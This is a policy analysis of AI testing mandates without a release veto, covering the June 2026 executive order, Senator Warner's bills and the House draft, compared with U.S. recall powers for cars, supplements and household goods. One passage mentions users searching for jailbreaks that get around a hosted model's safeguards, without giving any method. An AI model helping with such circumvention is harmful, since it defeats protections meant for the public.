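# Recall and withdrawal powers as a backstop for AI testing without a release veto

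## Testing before release without the power to stop it

Recall and withdrawal powers allow a public authority to act against a product that is already on the market. Regulators of cars, food and household goods have long relied on them. They became an issue for artificial intelligence in 2026, because American lawmakers proposed that AI developers let outsiders test or audit their most capable models while still deciding for themselves whether to release them. Under such a law, officials may learn that a model is dangerous but have no power to stop its release, so they can act only afterwards.

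### Three ways to control a risky product

Governments regulate dangerous products in roughly three ways. One is approval before sale, where the maker cannot lawfully sell a product until it persuades an agency, usually with test data, to approve it. New prescription drugs and airliners need this kind of approval. An agency that can forbid or delay a release has a release veto.

Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the legal standards and starts selling it. The regulator buys samples, collects complaints and steps in if it finds a problem. American cars are the usual example. New products reach buyers quickly, but the regulator first has to act when thousands of people already own the product, so the arrangement is only as good as the regulator's powers at that point.

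Under liability alone, no agency checks a product before or after sale. People it harms can sue the maker, and the prospect of paying damages should keep makers careful. Ordinary office software comes close to this arrangement. Liability works poorly when harm is hard to trace to one product or too large for the maker to pay for, and the harms that worry AI legislators tend to be both.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

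After-the-fact powers let a regulator take mild or severe action on a product already on the market. Restriction limits who may use the product, where, or for what, while it stays on sale. American pharmacies keep cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine behind the counter and limit how much each customer may buy, because people were turning the pills into methamphetamine. Withdrawal stops further supply. A supermarket that finds an allergen missing from a yogurt label removes the batch from its shelves but does not collect the tubs customers have already bought.

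Recall means fixing, retrieving or disabling copies already supplied. For example, the maker of a heater that catches fire writes to everyone who bought one and offers a repair or a refund. Recall is by far the hardest of these measures, because the maker has to know where the heaters went and the owners have to respond.

A testing mandate is a legal duty to let a government body, or an evaluator it accepts, test a model, usually before release. Drug law combines the right to test with the right to refuse, but a legislature can grant either without the other. It can require a company to hand over a model three weeks before launch and leave the launch decision to the company, whatever the testers find. The company must then wait, but the wait ends on the same day whether the results are reassuring, alarming or unfinished, and no official decides anything. With a veto, the release date depends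 on someone's judgment of the results.

### The executive order of June 2026

The federal government's own program is voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyberattack and cyberdefense abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models." The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework for these models, under which developers can ask whether a model crosses the threshold, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the general public would wait longer.

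Nothing in Section 3(c) of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden found no penalty for developers that decline to take part, but warned that these companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

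A government that cannot stop a model's release may still want a month with it beforehand, mostly to gain time. Much of the order concerns patching, including a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. If a model is about to put strong hacking skills into many hands, defenders who get it first can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, even without a veto. Early access helps less with dangers that have no patch, such as a model that gives good advice on making a pathogen, because a month's notice does not make anyone immune.

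The disclaimer in section 3(c) applies only to that section of the order. The order's general provisions preserve every agency's existing legal authority, including any power over released models.

### Senator Warner's bills

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants to make access compulsory. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would require developers to give access 45 days before release. On September 29, 2026, he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner would keep pressing for it.

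Warner had introduced a separate Senate bill in July, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, with a shorter period and no veto. It would require a provider to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The provider would have to supply everything needed to run the model independently, including configuration files and software libraries. The bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power.

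The bill also creates an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, which would decide which capabilities count as seriously risky and write best practices on matters such as documentation, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Its members would come from the standards institute NIST, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, along with outside experts, some of them from AI companies. They would decide by majority vote. The board would not rule on particular models and would have no power to delay them.

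The NSA does not have the power to stop a release either. After testing, its director would share guidance "to inform voluntary vendor actions." The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), called the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime." The firm also noted that the drafters included no rule for tests still unfinished when the 21 days end and no procedure for settling disputes over the results.

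The public registry gives NIST no express veto over release. A provider must register a frontier model with NIST before selling it, and NIST writes the rules for adding and removing entries, but the U.S. Senate text gives NIST no ground for refusing a registration. The daily fine applies when a provider fails to give access, not when it fails to register.

That fine is at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance. The minimum comes to $36.5 million over a year, which the largest AI companies could absorb, although the bill sets no maximum. A company that skipped the access step keeps paying until the NSA issues the guidance, and the NSA controls the timing. The fine doesn't apply to a company that gave access on time, even if the guidance never comes, because that company has broken no duty.

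The bill provides for withdrawal only when a company has not let the NSA test its model. Before suing, the Attorney General must give the company seven days to put things right by taking the model off the market and giving the NSA access to it. If the company allows the test and the NSA finds that the model can break into power stations, the company receives only advice.

### The audits in the Great American AI Act

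The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would instead have private auditors do the checking, licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit. U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, as Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

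Such a developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of the law taking effect and twice a year after that. The auditor would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would judge whether the company follows its own published safety framework and whether its precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The timing alone makes these company audits different from a release test, since a model can come out the week after one.

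When an auditor finds a weakness, the report recommends corrections. Within 30 days of the audit, the company must tell the Center what it has done or intends to do, and 14 days later it must give the auditor a written description of the steps it has taken, "if any." The company may be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an auditor, refusing access, skipping the report, misstating something important in it or not keeping records, but not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations.

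The closest thing to a power to stop a release is elsewhere in the draft, in its rules on safety frameworks. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework, which has to cover how the company decides whether to deploy a model. If a company released a model that its framework ruled out as too dangerous, the Attorney General could seek an injunction "ensuring compliance," and a court might well take that to mean ordering the company to take the model down. This power is real but clearly limited, because the company sets its own danger threshold and can change it, provided that it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days.

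The Center's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license." Only auditors hold licenses, so the corrective action is probably theirs as well. A director might try to read the phrase as covering developers, but the list of finable offenses would stay the same. A confidentiality clause weighs against that reading, since it bars any government from regulating an activity using information that a company gave the Center in the course of the Center's duties. It is unclear how this clause would fit with the draft's provisions for referring violations to the Attorney General.

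The drafters seem to have expected gaps in legal authority, since the Center's director would have to report to Congress every year on any that keep the Center from ensuring adequate precautions. The U.S. House of Representatives draft would bar states for three years from regulating model development, but it spares state laws on what happens upon or after deployment, including distribution and use. A state with its own power to pull a model from sale could therefore keep that power.

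Industry critics nonetheless complained of an "aggressive auditing regime," the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July Obernolte and Trahan made this part of the draft a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and kept the independent audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, noted that the new bill cuts the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and creates a public registry of large developers. It concluded that "we can see a lot, but still only act on large events."

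### Where the copies are

How much later action can achieve depends on what the developer released. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

A hosted model's file stays on servers that the developer or a contracted cloud company controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can restrict the model by closing some accounts, blocking some countries or refusing some kinds of request. It can withdraw the model by switching it off, which also serves as a recall of the model itself because customers never held a copy.

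Anyone can download an open-weight model. The developer can partly withdraw it by deleting the download page, but this doesn't remove existing copies, and anyone who kept one can post it again. Unlike cars, downloaded files have no registered owners, so the developer has no list of who holds them. Any restriction on use would be a term in the license agreement, which the developer would have to enforce in court against each user.

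The House draft takes some account of this. Releasing the weights of a model that a company has so far only hosted can count as a "substantial modification," and the company must then publish a new report on the model's risks "before, or concurrently with" the release, so the report need not come first. Warner's July bill fits open-weight models badly. Its fine runs for each day that a model "controlled by that person" is available, and a developer that has taken down its own page could argue that it doesn't control the copies still in circulation. The cure is withdrawal from "interstate and foreign commerce," which a company can complete within hours for a hosted model but cannot carry out in full once a few thousand strangers have the file.

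Neither Warner's July bill nor the House draft would let an official order a model off the market simply because a test or an audit went badly, but other powers may. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used an existing authority to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both for everyone within hours, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). European Union law already provides for the withdrawal or recall of such models. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026), and Senate negotiators have drafted a power to block unsafe ones (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Where a country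 requires testing but has no veto, the value of the tests depends on what the government can still do if they find something bad and the developer releases the model anyway.

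## Cars in the United States: self-certification and recall

American car makers certify their own cars, so no agency approves a new model before dealers start selling it. If the car turns out to be dangerous, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Transportation Department, can order the maker to fix the cars already on the road. Congress set up this system in a 1966 law usually called the Vehicle Safety Act. The United States has therefore regulated a dangerous product for sixty years with strong powers after release and no release veto.

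### Standards and certificates

Each federal standard sets a minimum for one part of a car's performance, such as how quickly it must stop or how well its seat belts must hold a crash dummy. Under the Act, nobody may sell a new vehicle unless it meets the standards in force and carries the maker's certificate, a label permanently fixed to the car. The maker breaks the law if it issues a certificate it had reason to know was false.

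NHTSA buys vehicles already on sale and tests them against the standards, according to its public guide *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. If a car fails, the maker has to recall it for noncompliance.

A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, for instance because a fuel line cracks after two winters. So the Act has a second ground for recall, a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one. Courts have generally required more than a trivial number of failures in ordinary use. Most recalls are for defects. NHTSA (2026) counted 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, 649 for defects and 242 for noncompliance.

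### From a complaint to an order

Investigators hear about most defects from drivers and makers. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation receives more than 6,000 complaints a month, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). The agency says on its *Vehicle Recalls* page that its experts review every report and need no set number of them before they investigate. Makers must also file quarterly early-warning reports on claims of death, injury and property damage, on warranty repairs, and on reports of failing parts from dealers and employees.

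Investigators rank each suspected fault on a grid by how badly it could hurt someone, whether a driver would notice it in time, and how often it happens. A fault that could kill without warning gets at least a yellow rating even at the lowest frequency, while one that causes only minor injuries gets that rating only at the highest.

A formal investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA sends the maker detailed questions about the part and the incidents. If the answers do not settle the matter, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, in which it may run its own laboratory tests and ask rival makers about similar parts. NHTSA aims to finish the first stage within eight months and the second within 18 months, so an investigation that goes through both can take more than two years and still be on schedule.

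When the evidence points to a defect and the maker has done nothing, a panel of NHTSA experts may review the case, and the agency then sends the maker a recall request letter. If the maker refuses, the agency's next step is an initial decision that the vehicle is defective, with the evidence attached and a notice in the Federal Register. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the agency must then give the maker a chance to argue that there is no defect or that the defect does not affect safety. Any other interested person gets the same chance, in practice at a public meeting. The agency can make a final decision and order the maker to notify owners and fix the cars only after that.

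The maker can still challenge the order in court. During the case, NHTSA can require the maker to tell owners in writing that the government considers their cars defective and that the maker disagrees. A maker that doesn't send the notice required by the final order owes a penalty unless it wins the case or the judge suspends the order. The judge may suspend it only if the maker is likely to win.

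Companies rarely let a recall dispute go this far, but ARC Automotive, a Tennessee supplier of airbag inflators, did. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2015 after inflators ruptured and threw metal at people in the car. In April 2023 it asked ARC to recall about 67 million inflators, and ARC refused. NHTSA issued its initial decision in September and held the public meeting in October. In July 2024, nine years after the investigation began, the agency was still answering objections to that decision and had issued no final order.

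Fines back up these requirements. In 2015 Congress set the maximum at $21,000 per violation, counting each vehicle separately, and capped the total for a related series of violations at $105 million. Inflation adjustments have since raised the cap to roughly $139 million. A fine that size could ruin a parts supplier, but a large car maker can earn it back in a few days.

### What the maker has to do

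Manufacturers start most recalls because the law requires them to report their own safety defects. Under the statute, a manufacturer must report once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety. Read literally, this would let a company avoid reporting by never making that decision, so NHTSA counts from the day the company knew or should have known of the safety defect. The company has five working days from that date to file a report describing the defect, the vehicles affected and the proposed remedy.

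The maker must write to owners within 60 days, whether or not the repair is ready. The U.S. Code lets the maker choose between repairing the car, replacing it and refunding the price less depreciation. The owner pays nothing if the first buyer bought the car no more than 15 years before the recall. If the maker chooses repair but doesn't fix the car adequately within a reasonable time, it owes the owner a replacement or a refund.

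The law is strictest about cars that have not yet reached a buyer. A dealer may keep advertising a new car under recall but may not deliver it until it is repaired. Rental companies must stop renting affected cars within 24 hours of the notice, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of their vehicles. Under the U.S. Code's *Defects and noncompliance found before sale to purchaser*, the maker must buy back a dealer's unsold stock or supply the parts to fix it. The next section of the Code requires makers to keep the name and address of every first purchaser so that they can contact them.

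Nobody can make owners respond to a recall, though, so they can drive an unrepaired car for years. The ban on delivering unrepaired cars does not cover used cars, so a used-car dealer can legally sell one with an open recall.

### The record

The 891 recalls of 2025 covered 29.3 million vehicles. NHTSA classes 102 of them as "influenced," meaning the maker acted at the agency's urging during or after an investigation. These averaged about 145,000 vehicles each, against 18,000 for the rest, and accounted for half of all the vehicles recalled that year. Companies seem to volunteer small recalls fairly readily, but they more often need pushing on the expensive ones.

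Labeling a recall as the company's own decision probably understates NHTSA's influence. In 2019 the agency handled 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations, which it attributed partly to regular meetings where its staff and manufacturers review data together. A company that expects an investigation to end in a recall may well decide to recall after one of those meetings, and the recall is still recorded as its own decision.

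The Office of Defects Investigation had a little over 90 staff in 2020 to handle about 75,000 complaints a year. NHTSA as a whole lost roughly a quarter of its employees in 2025, when the Trump administration offered federal workers pay to leave. The number of influenced recalls still rose that year from 40 to 102. Investigations take so long that many of those behind these recalls must have started before the departures, so the effect of a smaller staff may not show until later.

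Getting cars repaired is harder than getting them recalled. When NHTSA measured, owners had brought in an average of 73.4 percent of the vehicles in recalls begun in 2024. The average for recalls begun between 2012 and 2022 was lower, at 65.8 percent weighted by the size of the recall, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a study that Congress ordered. The rate is around 87 percent for cars up to three years old, because their owners still go back to the dealer for service. As cars get older, people sell them, move house and use independent garages. Up to 30 percent of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls change owner or address in a single year.

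Recall letters often don't reach owners. One manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. A repair isn't always available, either. Manufacturers had a final remedy ready within two months in 79 percent of recalls from 2021 to 2025, but those recalls covered only 53 percent of the recalled vehicles, so owners in larger recalls tended to wait longer.

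### General Motors and Takata

Recall completion rates cover only defects that lead to a recall. In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million small cars, among them the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, because a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the ignition key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and cut power to the airbags, so they did not open in a crash. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

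GM engineers had known for about a decade that the ignition switch was weak. They had seen it fail before the Cobalt went on sale, and in 2005 the company rejected a fix, partly because of the cost. GM had classified the stalling as a customer convenience issue and was slow to connect it with the airbag failures. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. This later confused GM's investigators, because the problem disappeared in newer cars that seemed to have the same part.

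NHTSA also missed the defect. In 2007 one of its officials proposed an investigation into airbags that had failed to open in these cars, but a review panel saw no clear trend and declined to open one. That same year a Wisconsin state trooper, reporting on a fatal Cobalt crash, noted that the key had apparently moved to "accessory" before the impact and that the front airbags had not opened. Throughout this period, GM was required to report a defect within five working days. It paid a $35 million penalty, then the legal maximum, for failing to do so.

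In spring 2014, Calvin Scovel, the Transportation Department's inspector general, told a Senate subcommittee that his office had issued three audits since 2002 with recommendations for improving how NHTSA finds defects (Scovel 2014, *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*). The Toyota and GM cases had since raised questions about whether the agency and the industry were acting in time.

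Regulators and manufacturers were slow to find the defect in Takata's airbags and then could not reach all the cars. The Japanese supplier used a propellant that breaks down after years of heat and humidity, which can make the inflator explode when the airbag opens and spray the driver with metal. One inflator ruptured in a Honda in 2004, and Honda recalled about 4,000 cars in 2008. The recalls then grew by a few models and regions at a time until Takata conceded in 2015 that the defect was national. They eventually covered about 67 million inflators in the United States, where the explosions have killed at least 28 people.

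NHTSA calls the Takata airbag recall the largest and most complicated in the country's history. An independent monitor oversaw the repairs under a 2015 consent order, a settlement that went beyond what the statute requires. Some carmakers sent people door to door, and one such pilot found that nearly half of the registration records were wrong. Free towing and mobile mechanics helped a good deal, and in some cases repairs doubled. Even so, up to 30 percent of the affected vehicles ended up in the category NHTSA calls unreachable, because they had been scrapped, stolen or exported, or could no longer be traced through the records.

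Takata went bankrupt in 2017. Congress had anticipated such cases, and under the U.S. Code a manufacturer's recall duties survive bankruptcy and take priority among its debts.

### Recalls by software

Carmakers can now carry out some recalls by sending new software to the car over the air. In 2025 they fixed 4.4 million vehicles this way, in whole or in part. Owners do not have to open a letter or book an appointment, which removes the main reason ordinary recalls stay incomplete. NHTSA then has to determine whether the new software solves the problem.

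The best-known case is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes on the highway while the driver is supposed to stay ready to take over. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021 after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022. The agency came to believe that the system did too little to keep drivers paying attention. In December 2023, 28 months after the investigation opened, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. Tesla said it did not agree with the agency's analysis. The recall was a software update that added more prominent warnings and suspended Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

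Four months later NHTSA closed the investigation, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to have played a part. The same day, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and the agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily undo it. This was a new kind of failure for a recall, since owners can't switch off a brake repair.

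The 2023 recall of Cruise's robotaxis was simpler because Cruise, a GM subsidiary, owned and ran all of the cars. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit to run cars without a driver, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide. The 950 cars were already off the road when Cruise recalled their software in November. Cruise needed the state's permission to operate, so California could act within weeks, while NHTSA had no such permit to suspend.

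Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since had repeated recalls. In December 2025 it recalled its software because the cars could drive past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. It had already updated every affected car by then, so the recall was complete on the day it began. But Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a recall query that NHTSA opened on November 9, 2026, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. The 100 percent completion rate, which would be a great success in an ordinary car recall, meant only that every car had the same inadequate fix.

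Two Waymo recalls in 2026 involved freeway problems that look similar. In June, almost 4,000 cars were under recall because their software could not recognize construction zones and closed ramps, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that some had driven past the closure signs. At the end of November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars because they entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

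California again acted first when its motor vehicle department barred Waymo from state freeways days before the November recalls, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety." The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, a digest of press reports, is the source for this and for Waymo's statement that a fix for the lane problem was still in development. So the state's restriction was protecting people on the freeways while the recall promised a later repair.

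### What would carry over to AI

Car makers certify their vehicles against detailed federal standards, but AI developers have no such standards to certify against. The closest thing in the bills before Congress is the House draft's rule that a large developer must follow a safety framework it writes itself. A regulator with NHTSA's defect power could still act against an AI model without first writing standards, as long as it could persuade a court that the model was defective. Nearly three quarters of last year's car recalls were for defects rather than breaches of federal standards, and no federal standard specified how closely Tesla's Autopilot had to monitor the driver.

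The accident record would be harder to reproduce for AI. NHTSA receives tens of thousands of complaints a year, a national database of fatal crashes and quarterly reports from every large manufacturer, and it still missed the defective GM ignition switch. Much less information is available about AI accidents. A driver knows which car lost its steering, but the victim of a computer virus can't tell whether an AI model helped write it, or which one. The developer of a hosted model can check its own logs, but the developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what other people do with their copies.

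A testing mandate would make up for part of this. NHTSA normally starts learning about a car after people have bought it, whereas the testers of an AI model would already have results on its dangers on release day. The Vehicle Safety Act lets NHTSA base an initial decision on testing alone, and an AI regulator with the same power could open a case with the pre-release results instead of waiting for accidents. It would need to move much faster than NHTSA, since developers may replace a leading model several times in the 26 months that NHTSA allows itself for a full investigation.

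Under Warner's July bill, the NSA could only advise the developer. NHTSA also starts with informal methods, and car makers usually act without an order, but they know that refusing can lead to an initial decision, a public meeting and an order. Some also remember what GM paid for reporting late. A developer that declined the NSA's advice would face none of this. It also would not have to report itself, as car makers do, within days of learning that a model it had released was more dangerous than it had thought.

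A hosted model would be as easy to update as Waymo's fleet, since one company controls every copy. Recalling privately owned cars is harder, although state registration helps. NHTSA credits registration for vehicles' much higher recall completion rates compared with tires, child seats and other equipment, which most owners never register. Nobody registers downloaded models either, and a person who wanted one for its dangerous abilities would ignore a recall notice.

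A repair to an AI model would be less likely to last than a repair to a car. A new ignition switch stays in the car, and few owners would want the old one back, but many of the people an AI regulator worries about would prefer the unrepaired model. Users of a hosted model keep looking for jailbreaks that get around the latest safeguards, so the regulator would have to keep checking the remedy, as NHTSA is now doing with Waymo and the school buses. Anyone holding the weights of an open model can decline the new version. The Act's other remedies do not help much, since there is no purchase price to refund when a model was free to download.

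An incomplete recall is also less dangerous for cars than for AI models. Each repair removes one dangerous vehicle, so a recall that reaches 73 percent of them removes roughly 73 percent of the danger, and the remaining cars threaten mainly the people in and around them. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, one copy may be enough, and whoever has it can make more, so a recall that reached 99 percent of the downloads would leave most of that danger in place.

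## Who must prove the danger: supplements, consumer goods and medicines

The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. NHTSA has to show that a car is defective, so the car stays on the road if the evidence is evenly balanced. The maker of a new drug has to show that the drug is safe and effective, so equally balanced evidence keeps it off the market.

Two agencies can have the same power to remove a product but differ greatly in how much they can use it. The difference depends largely on what the agency must prove and how sure a judge must be. An agency may have to show that the product breaks a written standard, that it is too risky, or that it has already hurt people. In American civil cases the usual standard is a "preponderance of the evidence," meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Tests on an AI model will often give unclear results, and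 whether the model stays available will then depend on who has the burden of proof.

### Dietary supplements and ephedra

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets companies sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without approval. If an ingredient was not on the American market before October 1994, the company must usually send its safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 75 days before sale, but it does not need the FDA's approval to start selling. Warner's July bill would set up a similar wait for AI models.

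The FDA can act against a supplement already on sale if it presents a "significant or unreasonable risk" when used as the label directs. The government must prove each element of its case, under a provision of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act that a federal appeals court quoted in *Hi-Tech Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Crawford*. The FDA must also hear the company's side at least 10 days before it refers a case to the Justice Department, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FD&C*. The health secretary can declare a supplement an imminent hazard without waiting, but must then promptly start a formal proceeding to justify the decision.

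Ephedra was the hardest test of these rules. The herb contains ephedrine, a stimulant that raises blood pressure and heart rate, and companies sold it for weight loss, energy and athletic performance. The FDA published a bulletin on harmful reactions to it in September 1994, a month before the act became law. In June 1997 the agency proposed limiting each serving to less than 8 milligrams and requiring a label that told people to stop after seven days.

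The FDA's proposed dose limits for ephedra rested largely on reports of illness from consumers and doctors. In July 1999 Congress's audit office agreed that ephedra could cause serious harm but criticized the FDA for basing its limits on these reports. The FDA withdrew the limits in April 2000. Ephedrine-related reports to poison control centers had risen from 211 in 1997 to 407 in 1999. In 2001 the health department's inspector general found that reporting systems of this kind usually catch only a small share of the harm. The reports the FDA relied on were therefore too weak to support its limits, even though they probably understated the harm.

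The case against ephedra became much stronger in 2003. In February Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old Baltimore Orioles pitcher, died of heatstroke after taking an ephedra supplement. A review by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found 21 "sentinel events," including strokes, heart attacks and deaths. In each, records showed that the person had taken ephedra or ephedrine within the previous day, and investigators had ruled out other causes with reasonable certainty. In July the audit office found 14,684 complaint records at Metabolife, a leading seller, in which callers had reported at least one bad reaction. Of the events reported, 92 were serious. Where the records gave the dose, most people with serious reactions had stayed within the recommended amount.

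Metabolife's own files held evidence that the government needed to make its case. Supplement makers had no legal duty to report even serious reactions until Congress imposed one in 2006.

The FDA announced the ban on December 30, 2003, and notified more than 60 companies in writing, according to Nutraceuticals World's *FDA Bans Sale of Ephedra* (2004). The ban took effect on April 12, 2004, more than nine and a half years after the bulletin. In FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004), the agency argued that it had to prove a risk, but not that ephedra had injured particular people. It combined the reports with clinical studies and what scientists already knew about how ephedrine acts on the body. In its view, a risk was unreasonable if it outweighed the benefits. The best-supported benefit was modest, short-term weight loss, so even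 a fairly small risk of stroke was too much.

Nutraceutical, whose capsules supplied less than 10 milligrams a day, challenged this reasoning. In April 2005 a federal court in Utah ruled for the company, holding that the act did not allow the FDA to weigh risks against benefits. The Tenth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in August 2006 and found that the FDA had met its burden. On May 14, 2007, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Nutraceuticals World's *Battle Against Risk-Benefits Continues* (2007) reported.

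In January 2011 Congress gave the FDA power to order recalls of food, including supplements. The agency must find a reasonable probability that the food is adulterated or contains an undeclared allergen, and that it will cause serious illness or death. It must first invite the company to recall the food voluntarily, and it must offer a hearing within two days of ordering the company to stop distribution.

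The agency invoked this power in 2013 against OxyElite Pro, a weight-loss supplement linked to a cluster of liver failures in Hawaii. State doctors had noticed the cluster in September, and the maker agreed to a recall in November, a few days after the FDA's letter. The FDA did not order a recall until 2018, when a seller of the herb kratom refused to recall products contaminated with salmonella.

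The FDA also had an easier case against OxyElite Pro than against ephedra. The product contained a new ingredient, and the 1994 act treats such a supplement as unlawful if there is too little information to give reasonable assurance that it is safe. Ephedra had been on sale for years, so the FDA had to show that it posed a risk. The burden of proof doesn't explain the whole difference, because doctors also notice a cluster of liver failures in one state more easily than some extra heart attacks spread across the country.

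### Household goods and the Peloton Tread+

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most goods in American homes, such as toys and treadmills. Makers don't need its approval to sell them, but they must follow any safety standards it has set.

Under the U.S. Code, a maker, distributor or retailer must tell the CPSC "immediately" when it has information that reasonably supports concluding that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury. The CPSC's regulations allow 24 hours to report, after an investigation that should normally take no more than 10 working days. Companies therefore have to report while the danger is still uncertain, which partly makes up for the CPSC having to prove it.

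Ordering a recall is much harder, because the CPSC must first hold a formal hearing, much like a trial, and show that the defect creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. If it wins, it can choose between repair, replacement and refund, a choice that car law leaves to the maker. While the case continues, it can ask a court to stop sales for 30 days at a time.

Zen Magnets, a Colorado company, took the CPSC through this process. Its small, powerful magnets can trap and perforate the intestines of children who swallow several. The CPSC filed its complaint in 2012 and lost before an administrative judge in 2016. The commissioners reversed that ruling in 2017, and the company recalled the magnets in 2021 after further litigation. In the Los Angeles Times article *Peloton won’t recall treadmill that killed a child* (2021), William Wallace of Consumer Reports called the power to compel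 recalls "functionally unusable." The CPSC therefore negotiates nearly all of its recalls.

Publicity is the CPSC's main means of pressure in these negotiations, and Congress has restricted that too. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, requires the CPSC to give a company at least 15 days' notice before releasing information that identifies its product. The company can comment, and the CPSC must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and the disclosure fair. If the company still objects, it can ask a court to block the release. The CPSC generally cannot publish what a company has reported about its own product without a settlement, a formal complaint or the company's consent.

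The CPSC can shorten the notice period if it publishes a finding that public health and safety require it. Section 6(b) therefore gives companies time and a chance to argue, but no veto over warnings. The delay can still be harmful. The Los Angeles Times column described the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies that sold nearly 5 million units. Consumer advocates said 6(b) kept the public from learning of the more than 30 deaths associated with the sleeper until the company recalled it in 2019.

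Peloton sold a treadmill called the Tread+, whose raised belt could pull a child, a pet or a ball under the back of the machine. The company began receiving reports of this in December 2018, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). A child died in early March 2021. By the time Peloton reported the hazard to CPSC that month, it had received more than 150 reports, 13 of them involving injuries.

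The CPSC asked for a recall, and Peloton refused. On April 17, 2021, the agency used the exception for public health and safety to publish an urgent warning. CPSC (2021) listed 39 incidents and told families with small children to stop using the treadmill. The agency included Peloton's reply in the same release, as the law required. In it, the company called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said the treadmill was safe. Fortune (2021) pointed out that the warning, unlike a recall, gave owners who followed it no right to a refund or repair.

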